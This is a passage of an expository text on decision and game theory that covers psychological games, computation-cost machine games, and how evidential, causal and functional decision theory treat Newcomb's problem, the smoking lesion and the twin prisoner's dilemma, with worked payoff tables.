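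The mother's outcomes do not allow this. A constant act for "Abigail gets it by a fair toss" would have to yield that outcome on both heads and tails, but if Abigail gets the treat either way, the toss was not fair. Savage's theory also includes every mixed act, such as one that yields "Abigail gets it outright" on heads and "Benjamin gets it by a fair toss" on tails, which makes no sense either. Adding detail to an outcome about how it came about reduces the number of acts that can yield it.

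Savage was not troubled by impossible acts. When the game theorist Robert Aumann raised a related objection in a 1971 letter, Savage replied that he was willing to say he would not mind being hanged, so long as it did no damage to his health or reputation. He thought such fantasies helped separate the value of an outcome from the circumstances in which it usually occurs. This is easier to accept for a hanging, which someone can at least imagine surviving by a miracle, than for a fair toss that Abigail is bound to win, which is a contradiction.

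The cells can instead contain the chances themselves, so that tossing yields "each child has a half chance" on both heads and tails. *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* includes a table of this kind. The toss is then a constant act, and no contradiction arises. But the cell contains little more than a description of the act, and its utility no longer comes from weighing who might get the treat.

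Jeffrey's theory avoids the difficulty because it does not need constant acts. It treats "Abigail gets it by a fair toss" like any other proposition. The probability of this proposition is a half if the mother tosses a coin and zero if she gives the treat away outright, but she can assign it a desirability in either case. Bradley and Stefánsson use Jeffrey's framework partly for this reason, since it lets an agent have preferences about chances as well as goods. One drawback is that an agent's preferences generally determine its probabilities less precisely in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's.

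### Newcomb's problem with fuller outcomes

Adding detail to the outcomes changes much less in Newcomb's problem. Each cell of the decision table could include how the agent reached its decision, but an agent that cares only about money values $1,000,000 equally whether it thought for an hour or followed a habit. The utilities therefore stay the same, and taking both boxes is still better in each column.

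If an agent is ashamed of greed, and the shame of taking both boxes outweighs the value of an extra $1,000, taking one box is better whatever the closed box contains. Causal and evidential decision theory then both recommend taking one box. But the shame makes this an easier problem than Newcomb's, because the agent would take one box even if the predictor had filled the closed box by tossing a coin.

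A change to the mother's story separates the two kinds of dependence. Suppose a grandmother disapproves of tossing coins for treats, and brings a cake if she predicts that the mother will decide without tossing a coin. The cake is worth 5 to the mother, and the grandmother's prediction is right 99% of the time, whether or not the mother tosses a coin.

| | Predicted no toss | Predicted a toss |
|---|---|---|
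| Give it to a child outright | 15 | 10 |
| Toss for it | 16 | 11 |

The values in the bottom row are higher by 1 because the outcomes include how the choice was made. Tossing is better in both columns, so a causal decision theorist would toss. With probabilities conditional on the act, giving the treat outright is worth 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 10 = 14.95, and tossing is worth 0.01 × 16 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.05, so an evidential decision theorist would give it outright.

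The four utilities would be the same even if the grandmother were only guessing. They represent how much the mother cares about fairness and cake, but nothing written in the cells can represent how the grandmother's prediction varies with the way the mother decides.

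## Games whose payoffs depend on beliefs or on the cost of computing

Game theorists can represent the effect of a belief like the grandmother's with a psychological game, in which a payoff can depend on what the players believe about one another's choices. In a machine game, the players choose computer programs, and a payoff can depend on how much computation a program uses to reach its answer.

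### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

The economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games in 1989. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, extended their theory and illustrate it with Abi, who takes a taxi and feels guilty if she tips less than the driver expects. If she has w dollars and tips m, her utility is

w − m − 2 · max(μ − m, 0),

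where μ is the tip she thinks the driver expects. Each dollar she holds back below μ saves her one dollar and costs her two in guilt, and a dollar above μ gains her nothing, so she tips exactly μ. A $3 tip leaves her with a utility of w − 3 if she thinks the driver expects $3, but only w − 7 if she thinks he expects $5.

An ordinary payoff function has the form uᵢ(z), where z is how the game ends. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti replaced it with uᵢ(z, bᵢ), where bᵢ stands for all of player i's beliefs at the start of the game. These include beliefs about the other players' strategies, beliefs about the others' beliefs (such as the one Abi's utility depends on), and so on without end.

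Ordinary game theory also includes beliefs, for instance about a rival's costs, but they concern facts that are settled before anyone plays. The beliefs in bᵢ are about what the players will do. Nobody can fill in the payoffs before solving the game, because the payoffs depend on beliefs that are part of the solution.

In an ordinary game, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, state the psychological version for games in which everyone moves once. Beliefs b* and strategies σ* form an equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

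1. b* = β(σ*), where β(σ*) stands for the beliefs of players who are all certain that everyone follows σ*, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on.
2. uᵢ(bᵢ*, σ*) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ*, σ′) for every player i and every σ′ that differs from σ* only in player i's strategy.

The same bᵢ* appears on both sides of the inequality. A player who considers switching therefore holds all beliefs fixed, even though the switch would make the other players' beliefs false. As *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) points out, checking whether σ* is an equilibrium requires only the payoffs for the beliefs that match σ*.

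Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti's bravery game has two players, and only one of them does anything. Bob can act boldly or timidly while Ann waits. Bob cares what Ann thinks of him, and β is the probability that he thinks she gives to his acting boldly. Battigalli and Dufwenberg report the payoffs as 2 − β for acting boldly and 3(1 − β) for acting timidly:

| | Ann expects timidity (β = 0) | Ann is undecided (β = ½) | Ann expects boldness (β = 1) |
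|---|---|---|---|
| Act boldly | 2 | 1½ | 1 |
| Act timidly | 3 | 1½ | 0 |

Bob does better by acting boldly whenever β is above a half. He therefore does whatever Ann is certain he will do, so certainty of boldness and certainty of timidity are both equilibrium beliefs. At exactly a half, Bob is indifferent, so this is also an equilibrium belief. No other value of β is. At β = 0.6, for example, Bob would certainly act boldly, so Ann should have expected this with a probability of 1.

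An ordinary problem with one active player cannot have three separate equilibria like these, because if two acts tie for best, every way of randomising between them ties as well. Bob gets 3 in the timid equilibrium and 1 in the bold one, but if Ann already expects him to be bold, being timid would get him 0 rather than 3.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues work through another game from the 1989 paper, in which someone submits a proposal that goes at random to one of two referees. One referee always rejects. The other accepts only if the proposer seems confident enough. Greater confidence makes the proposer happier about an acceptance and much unhappier about a rejection. The proposal is most likely to be accepted, with probability one half, in the equilibrium where the second referee is sure to accept. This is also the worst equilibrium for the proposer, whose expected utility is −1, because a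 confident proposer suffers so much when the first referee rejects the proposal. When both referees are sure to reject, the proposer expects rejection and gets 0.

### When an equilibrium exists, and why working backwards can fail

Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that a finite psychological game has at least one equilibrium if its payoff functions are continuous, which means that a small change in beliefs never makes a payoff jump. (Their theorem is about sequential equilibria, in which players also choose well at points that the game never reaches.)

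A game whose payoffs depend on beliefs may have no equilibrium if the payoffs change discontinuously with those beliefs. In *Language-based Games* (2013), Bob wants to propose to Alice when she isn't expecting it. If she thinks he will propose with probability α, proposing is worth 1 − α to him and not proposing is worth α. In equilibrium, α must equal the probability that he proposes. Bob is indifferent at α = ½, so proposing with probability ½ is an equilibrium. Now suppose that proposing is worth 2 if α is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher, while not proposing is always worth 1. If α is at most ½, Bob is sure to propose, so α would have to be 1. If α is higher, he is sure not to propose, so α would have to be 0. The game has no equilibrium because the payoff for proposing jumps from 2 to 0 without passing through 1, the value at which Bob would be indifferent.

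Games with a sequence of moves raise a further difficulty. Game theorists usually solve these games by backward induction. They find the best act at the last move, then the best act at the move before it given what will follow, and so on to the start. This works when the payoffs at the end are known in advance.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's main example is a trust game. Ann can end the game at once, which gives her and Bob $1 each, or she can trust Bob with $4, which he can either share equally or keep for himself. If they care only about money, Bob would keep it all, so Ann doesn't trust him. But suppose Bob feels guilty about letting Ann down, so that keeping the money is worth 4 − 5β to him, where β is his estimate of how likely Ann thought he was to share. He then prefers to share only if β is above 0.4. Backward induction can't determine his choice at the last move, because his best act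 depends on what Ann expected at the beginning, and her expectation should depend on what he will do.

The game has three equilibria. In the first, Ann trusts Bob and he shares. In the second, she doesn't trust him, and he would have grabbed if she had. In the third, she thinks there is a 40% chance he would share, and she doesn't trust him because she would need that chance to be at least 50%.

Bob can reason forwards from Ann's move. If she trusts him, she must have thought he was at least 50% likely to share, so he puts β at a half or more. Grabbing is then worth at most 1½ to him, so he shares, and if Ann foresees this, she trusts him. This argument relies on Bob revising his beliefs during the game. In the 1989 theory, only beliefs held before the first move could affect payoffs, which was one of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's reasons for extending it.

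Backward induction fails in another way if a player's utility depends on the player's own plan. In a variant of the trust game, Ann can opt out, which gives her nothing, or trust Bob. He can then grab $3 and leave her $1, or let her choose between splitting the $4 equally and rewarding him with $3 while she keeps $1. Ann hates disappointment, and she loses, say, 10 units of utility for each dollar she gets below what she expected. Suppose she thinks Bob is equally likely to grab or to let her divide the money.

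- If she plans to trust Bob and split, she expects $1.50 on average. If Bob grabs, she is 50 cents short, and her utility is 1 − 5 = −4. If he doesn't, it is 2. The plan is worth −1.
- If she plans to trust Bob and reward him, she gets $1 whatever he does and can't be disappointed. The plan is worth 1.

Rewarding Bob is the better plan, but if he lets Ann divide the money, she will prefer to split it, since $2 is better than $1 and she no longer has anything to fear. No plan is best both at the start and at the last move. If Ann knows this about herself, she opts out and gets 0. Savage advised treating a whole plan as one row, which assumes that a plan matters only through what it leads to, but Ann's plan also determines how she will feel about the result.

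### Newcomb's problem as a psychological game

Geanakoplos later wrote *The hangman's paradox and Newcomb's paradox as psychological games*, which Wolpert and Benford cite. A simple way to write Newcomb's problem as a psychological game is to give the predictor the role of Ann in the bravery game, who makes no move and only has a belief about the agent.

Let q be the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking one box. To keep the predictor's 1% error rate, suppose the closed box contains the million with probability 0.01 + 0.98q. Taking one box then has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × (0.01 + 0.98q), and taking two boxes pays $1,000 more.

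| | Predictor expects one box (q = 1) | Predictor expects two boxes (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take two boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

The only equilibrium is in the bottom right, where the agent takes both boxes and expects $11,000, and the predictor is certain that the agent will take both. In the top left the predictor's belief also matches the act, but the agent would gain $1,000 by switching to two boxes, because switching wouldn't change the belief. Bob's game had several equilibria because Ann's belief changed which of his acts was better. Here the predictor's belief adds the same amount to both rows, so it doesn't change which act is better.

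As in the story, the agent's payoff in this form depends on someone else's belief about the choice, and that belief is correct in equilibrium. The agent can't change that belief by choosing differently, just as Newcomb's agent can't change the contents of the closed box.

What the equilibrium condition drops is the way the belief varies with the act. If β(a) is the belief that matches act a, then an act a* is an equilibrium only if

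u(a*, β(a*)) ≥ u(a, β(a*)) for every act a.

An evidential decision theorist would instead choose the act that maximises u(a, β(a)), which is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. These values are in the top left and bottom right cells of the table. The payoff function includes both, but the equilibrium condition does not involve comparing them. The requirement to take two boxes therefore comes from the definition of equilibrium, not the notation, and someone who favours one box has no reason to accept that definition as neutral.

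The condition also fails to connect the forecast to the choice when the agent is undecided. In the table used to answer Wolpert and Benford, the agent gave each act a probability of 50%, and the forecast was still right 99% of the time. In the psychological game, a correct belief about such an agent is q = ½. The closed box is then full half the time whichever act the agent performs, so the predictor knows the odds but can't tell which act the agent will perform.

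The game also does not describe how the predictor came to be right. Battigalli and Dufwenberg justify correct beliefs by supposing that intelligent players can replicate one another's reasoning. A predictor might replicate the agent's reasoning, scan the agent's brain, or use the agent's past record, and the payoffs would be the same.

The predictor could also be a player with its own moves and payoffs. Wolpert and Benford mention that much of the literature treats it this way, for example as an opponent whose utility is the negative of the agent's. But such an opponent would leave the closed box empty whatever it expected the agent to do, so it would not need a prediction. A predictor rewarded for being right fits the story better. The only equilibrium is still that the agent takes both boxes and the predictor forecasts this.

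### Charging for computation

In every game so far, the players lose no utility by working out their best strategies. The economist Ariel Rubinstein dropped this assumption in 1986 and later developed the idea with Dilip Abreu. In Rubinstein's model, each player chooses a finite automaton, a very simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of internal states and switches between them according to what the other player does. A player's utility depends on the machine's moves and on how many states it has, because more states mean a more complicated procedure.

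Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, generalise this to any computer program. Each player may have some private information, which serves as the program's input, and the program's output is the player's act. The program may also use random numbers. A complexity function assigns a number to the program together with its input. The number can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or a mixture of these, and because it depends on the input, a program can be quick on easy cases and slow on hard ones. Player i's utility is

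uᵢ(t, a, c),

where t lists everyone's private information, a everyone's acts and c the complexity of everyone's programs. An ordinary game leaves out c. Since c covers all the programs, a player can also care about finishing before a rival.

Halpern and Pass's first example has only one player, who receives a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or give no answer. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and no answer pays $1. If computing doesn't reduce the payoff, the player should always work out the answer, however long the number is. Most people would surely give up on a long enough number and take the dollar.

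In the detailed version, the number lies between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹, so it has 31 digits. A program that takes less than two units of time costs nothing, and a slower one costs 2. Giving a fixed answer takes one unit, and testing any number of this size takes more than two. About 2.9% of odd numbers of this size are prime, so the main options are:

| Program | Average payoff | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
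| Play safe on every number | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer "not prime" to every number | about −27 | 0 | about −27 |
| Test the number and answer correctly | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Playing safe is best. Without the cost column, testing would be.

Suppose the number is prime. The best program for that number prints "prime" without looking at it, which takes one unit of time and earns 2. This breaks a rule of ordinary games, where a policy that is best overall also picks the best act for each possible observation, as the walker did by following the forecast. In the prime game, each number has a fixed answer that would earn 2, but a program can find that answer only by running the test, which lowers its payoff.

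Halpern and Pass admit that talking about the best program for a given number assumes that the player already knows the payoff of each answer, and therefore whether the number is prime. They suggest another model with two states of nature, one in which the number is prime and one in which it isn't, and probabilities that represent the player's uncertainty. One of these states is mathematically impossible, but a player who hasn't done the calculation doesn't know which.

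A larger assumption is that running a program has a cost for players but choosing one does not. Halpern and Pass assume that everyone knows each program's cost and which program is best, which they defend for players with enough experience of the game. For less experienced players, finding the best program may be harder than testing the number.

### Why rock-paper-scissors can have no equilibrium

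In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 for using one that randomises.

Neither player can randomise in an equilibrium of this game. A randomising player's average payoff, before costs, is an average over the moves the program might make, so at least one of those moves does at least as well by itself. Always making that move costs 1 less, so the player would switch. If both players make fixed moves, a player who isn't winning can do better by changing to the move that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, and this remains true for any costs as long as the three fixed moves cost the same and randomising costs more.

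The reason is similar to the one in the surprise proposal. A tiny change in the probabilities makes the utility jump, because a program that always plays rock costs 1 and one that plays rock 99.9% of the time costs 2.

Halpern and Pass get the same result without penalising randomness directly. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and programs randomise by tossing a fair coin. After T tosses, every probability is a whole number divided by 2ᵀ, which can never equal one third. A program can toss twice, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, scissors on tails then heads, and start again on two tails. Each move then has a probability of exactly one third, but there is no limit on how many tosses the program might need. If both players use this program but have it play rock after 10,000 tails in a row, neither can gain more than a minute amount by switching, which is close enough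 to an equilibrium for most purposes. Halpern and Pass also show that if randomising is free, an equilibrium exists under fairly natural conditions.

Penalties for computation can also create equilibria. According to the usual theory, two players who repeat the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds should betray each other in every round, because betrayal is best in the last round, hence in the one before, and so on. In experiments, people often cooperate. Halpern and Pass consider players who are penalized for using memory and care less about later rounds. The strategy "tit for tat" starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player does best to cooperate until the final round and then betray, but this requires keeping count of the rounds. With Halpern and Pass's payoffs, the betrayal gains 2. If each round counts for 90% of the one before,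 a gain of 2 after a hundred rounds is worth about 0.00005 at the start, so even a very small penalty for the memory used in counting outweighs it.

One objection is that the right choice of costs can explain any behaviour. Describing outcomes in ever more detail raises a similar worry. Halpern and Pass concede that almost any strategies form an equilibrium if switching away from them is costly enough. They reply that people really do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because changing is a nuisance, and that simple costs for memory or randomness explain the behaviour in their examples. The prisoner's dilemma supports their reply because a cost for memory is plausible on other grounds, whereas a cost chosen only to fit the behaviour would explain very little.

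### Beliefs about a choice and the procedure behind it

In the bravery game, Bob's payoff for acting boldly is the same whether he acts by reflex or after an hour of agonising, as long as Ann expected boldness to the same degree in both cases. A machine game can lower his payoff for the hour of agonising, but its payoff function takes only private information, acts and complexities as inputs, so his payoff can't depend on Ann's opinion of him.

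The choice of program also affects what a player knows. In an ordinary game, the rules specify what each player can observe and remember at each move. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), this depends on the program, because a program that doesn't store an earlier move can't act on it later. The program therefore partly determines which situations it has to cover.

Halpern and Pass define "complexity" more broadly than the word suggests, allowing any rule that assigns a whole number to a program and its input. A rule could assign 0 to programs that go through their options in alphabetical order and 1 to all others, which is enough to represent the contest that pays only for alphabetical order.

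It could also record which boxes a program takes in Newcomb's problem. A program that takes one box would then get $990,000 and a program that takes both would get $11,000, so the best program would take one. The psychological game gave the opposite answer because it held the predictor's belief fixed when the agent considered switching, whereas here changing the program also changes the forecast. But this amounts to letting the agent choose its program before the predictor examines it, which an agent already facing the boxes can no longer do. If the forecast is instead a fact of nature with the same probabilities for every program, taking both boxes is best again. The predictor doesn't read the agent's code in either version, since that would require a game whose programs can receive one another as input.

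## How evidential, causal and functional decision theory evaluate Newcomb's problem

In the machine game, the best program took one box if changing the program also changed the forecast, and both boxes if the forecast stayed the same. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory (EDT, CDT and FDT) differ on a similar question. Under all three, an agent imagines doing each act and chooses the one with the best expected result, but the theories disagree about whether Newcomb's agent should also imagine a different forecast when it imagines taking both boxes.

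Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use one formula for all three theories, adapted from Gibbard and Harper:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ) · U(oⱼ)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and P(a ↪ oⱼ) is the probability of outcome oⱼ in a hypothetical situation where the agent does a. The philosopher James Joyce proved that agents who satisfy certain axioms maximise a quantity of this form, but his theorem leaves open how to construct the hypothetical situation. The three theories construct it differently:

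- EDT conditions on the act, so the probability is P(oⱼ | a). The agent supposes that it has learned that it does a.
- CDT intervenes on the act, so the probability is P(oⱼ | do(a)). The agent supposes that its act changes to a, along with whatever the act causes, and that everything else stays the same.
- FDT intervenes on the agent's decision function, so the probability is P(oⱼ | do(F = a)), where F is the function's output. The agent supposes that the function returns a wherever anyone computes it.

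Yudkowsky and Soares use a choice between picking up a $1 bill and a $100 bill to illustrate the difference between learning and intervening. If the agent learned that it had picked up the $1, it might conclude that it had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if it simply switched from the $100 to the $1, it would be $99 poorer.

### Conditioning on the act

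If the predictor is right 99% of the time about each act, an evidential agent calculates:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

It therefore takes one box, and would even if the predictor were much less accurate. If the predictor is right with probability R, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × R, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − R). One box is better whenever R is above 0.5005. Neal points out that if the closed box held only ten times as much as the open one, an accuracy above 0.55 would be enough.

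Nozick assumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Under EDT this would be a large mistake, because the expected value is then $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both. Neal thinks that many people would take one box at 60%. Anyone who would take both boxes at 60% and one at 99% is following neither EDT nor CDT, and needs some other reason for switching.

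The calculation also assumes that the predictor's record with other people applies to this agent. EDT uses the agent's probabilities given everything it knows, and Neal stipulates that nothing the agent knows about itself changes the 99%. This condition is easier to believe when the predictor is very accurate. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an unusual agent might suspect it is among the 10% whom the predictor gets wrong.

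An evidential agent's choice can also depend on what it expects to do. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent must take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, in which case it will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, which would mean a net loss of $900, so the agent takes the $1, as it expected. If it had been almost certain that it would take the $100, the same reasoning would have led it to take the $100. A causal or functional agent takes the $100 in either case, because its choice has no influence on cosmic rays.

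### Intervening on the act

The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes with a graph that has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In a graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition influences both its act and the forecast. The forecast determines the contents of the closed box, and the payoff depends on the act and those contents. To evaluate do(one box), the agent sets the act to "one box", removes the arrow from the predisposition to the act, and recalculates only the act's direct and indirect effects. The forecast is not one of these effects, so its probability stays the same.

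As with Lewis's dependency hypotheses, taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more under CDT than taking only the closed box, whatever the agent's probability q that the closed box is full. An agent that knows it follows CDT expects to take both boxes, so its q is about 0.01. Taking both is then worth $11,000, the same as under EDT. But EDT values taking only the closed box, which this agent rejects, at $990,000, the average for agents who do so. CDT values it at $10,000, the average this agent would get if it left the open box behind and the forecast stayed the same.

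### Intervening on the decision function

FDT treats the agent's choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes the agent's beliefs, preferences and observations as input and returns an act. More than one physical system can compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly will too, even though neither affects the other and their designs may be quite different.

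Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems' behaviours subjunctively depend on a function if both systems compute it. Subjunctive dependence is broader than causal dependence but narrower than correlation. If a clerk in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, the writing depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. But if the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

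The predictor in Newcomb's problem does not need to run an exact copy of the agent's decision function. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an accurate mental model of the agent is enough, and errors in the model weaken the dependence without removing it. FDT's graph has an arrow from the function's output to the act and another to the forecast. If the agent sets the output to "one box", its body takes one box and the closed box is full with probability 0.99. If it sets the output to "two boxes", its body takes both and the closed box is full with probability 0.01. The expected payoffs are the same as under EDT:

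| | Take one box | Take two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, if the agent expects to take two boxes (q = 0.01) | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, if the agent expects to take one box (q = 0.99) | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a functional agent takes only one box even if it can predict its own choice. Such an agent is almost certain that it will take one box, and so 99% certain that the closed box is full. This might seem a reason to take the extra $1,000 too, but they reply that the agent evaluates this change of mind in the same way as any other act. It can take both boxes only if its decision function returns "two boxes", and in that hypothetical the predictor has probably left the closed box empty.

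They reject the dominance argument for taking both boxes for the same reason. The argument compares the two acts while holding the forecast fixed, which they liken to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum is still 7336. If the forecast changes with the act, taking both boxes no longer dominates. Whether an act dominates therefore depends on how the hypothetical situations are constructed, so a causal decision theorist can't use CDT's version of dominance as neutral evidence for CDT. FDT's version is also no evidence against a causal decision theorist who thinks the forecast should stay fixed because it is in the past.

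### The smoking lesion

EDT and FDT give the same figures for Newcomb's problem, but they disagree in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms. The problem is set in a world where smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000, and it cannot tell whether it has the lesion.

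To keep the numbers simple, suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that everyone who has it smokes and nobody else does. The three theories then give:

| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| CDT | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| FDT | $500,500 | $500,000 |

EDT's figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of taking two boxes. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so an evidential agent doesn't smoke. A causal agent uses the overall 50% probability of cancer for both acts, so it finds smoking $1,000 better.

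A functional agent also smokes, because its decision function has no influence on the cancer. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the lesion doesn't model how the agent decides.

FDT's margin is only $500 because, in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, the lesion changes the agent's preferences. Smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion and costs those without it $1, and agents do not know which preferences they have. Since preferences are an input to the decision function, the function's output can differ between the two groups. An agent with the lesion considers changing the output for people with its preferences. This changes its act only if it has the lesion, which it thinks is 50% likely, so it expects to gain half of $1,000 by smoking.

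Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem alike, and either take two boxes and smoke or take one box and refrain. Yudkowsky replied in 2010 by imagining two binding commitments offered to an agent that follows causal decision theory. The agent would accept a commitment to take one box, offered before the forecast, because it makes the predictor more likely to fill the closed box. The agent would refuse a commitment never to smoke, offered before any cancer develops, because it does not reduce the risk of cancer. The two problems therefore differ in a way that matters even to a causal agent. But the argument does not settle whether an agent that has made no commitment should still take one box after the forecast.

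The smoking lesion is a weaker objection to EDT than it looks. According to philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", the lesion affects the choice through a desire to smoke that the agent can notice. Noticing the desire already gives the agent the evidence about the lesion, and smoking adds none, so EDT then also recommends smoking. The correlation in the story is also odd. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* includes a graph in which the lesion doesn't influence an agent's decision theory or beliefs. In such a population, the lesion can influence smoking only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the problem, although they think it points to a real weakness in EDT.

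*Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses a related case from Joyce in which the agent can shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30 and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of everyone else, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Two-thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, so an evidential agent values shooting at about −17 and does not shoot.

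The story is incomplete for a functional agent, because a lesion can't change the output of a fixed function on a fixed input and must influence the act in some other way. *Cheating Death in Damascus* considers the possibility that some people shoot or refrain automatically, whatever their decision function returns. If automatic behaviour is equally common among people with and without the lesion, an agent whose decision function is in control should assume the ordinary 20% chance of having the lesion. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so the agent shoots. Other ways of completing the story could give a different answer, as the paper acknowledges. Applying FDT therefore sometimes requires more information about how an agent arrives at its act than a table of payoffs and correlations contains.

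### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against someone who reasons exactly as it does. The two are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs from Newcomb's problem, with "cooperate" in place of "one box" and the twin's choice in place of the forecast. A causal agent defects because its choice has no effect on the twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An evidential agent cooperates because its cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate. A functional agent cooperates because it and the twin compute the same function. It considers which output of that function would be best, comparing $1,000,000 each if both cooperate with $1,000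 each if both defect.

Lewis (1979) bases an argument on the match between the two tables. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner can get $1,000 by informing on the other. If one refuses to inform, the other receives a million dollars in an opaque box. From either prisoner's point of view, the $1,000 is available, and the million depends on the other's choice, which they cannot influence.

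The remaining difference is that Newcomb's problem has a predictor. Lewis argued that this does not matter, because one way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and see what it does. A partner who thinks like the prisoner is such a replica, even if nobody uses the partner's choice to make a prediction. Lewis concluded that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Steven Brams had already described it as a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975).

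If Lewis is right, nobody can dismiss Newcomb's problem as a fantasy, because prisoner's dilemmas are common. The partner does not have to be a perfect replica. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating whenever the partner is more than 50.05% likely to make the same choice, the same threshold as for the predictor.

Woodward (2006) rejects the comparison in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. One objection is that the two tables have the same payoffs but not necessarily the same probabilities. Newcomb's problem specifies how accurate the predictor is, whereas the ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't specify how alike the prisoners are. A prisoner who knows nothing about the partner's reasoning may have no reason to expect the partner to make the same choice. All three theories would then recommend defecting. Lewis's argument therefore applies only to prisoners who believe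 that their choices are correlated.

### Supposing that a function has a different output

FDT's main difficulty is that it requires agents to suppose something impossible. If an agent's decision function returns "one box" on a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent must consider what would happen if the same function returned "two boxes" on the same input.

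A counterpossible is a conditional with an impossible supposition. In Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, every counterpossible is true, because the supposition holds in no possible world. So "if the function returned two boxes, the closed box would be empty" and "if the function returned two boxes, the closed box would be full" are both true, and an agent can't use them to compare its options.

CDT does not have this problem. When a causal agent who expects to take two boxes imagines taking one, it imagines that the predictor has probably made a mistake. Such a mistake is unlikely if the predictor is right 99% of the time, but it is possible.

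Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Functional agents also need only a small part of a general theory, enough to work out how a prediction would differ if their own function had a different output. People are already fairly good at thinking about how their choices bear on what others predict.

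The comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent that is still deliberating, because it does not yet know its function's output, just as mathematicians do not yet know whether the twin prime conjecture is true. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a functional agent is almost certain it will take one box, and it still has to evaluate taking both. Evaluating that option is more like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 3159.

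The agent could try to get around the problem by asking what would happen if it used a different function. This supposition is possible, but it doesn't help, because the predictor has modelled the function that the agent really uses. For the forecast to match the act, the agent would have to imagine that the predictor made its forecast as if the real function behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

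A predictor's model will rarely be an exact copy of the agent's function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* notes that FDT therefore also needs an account of how similar two functions are, to determine how much the output of one should change when the agent imagines a change in the output of the other.

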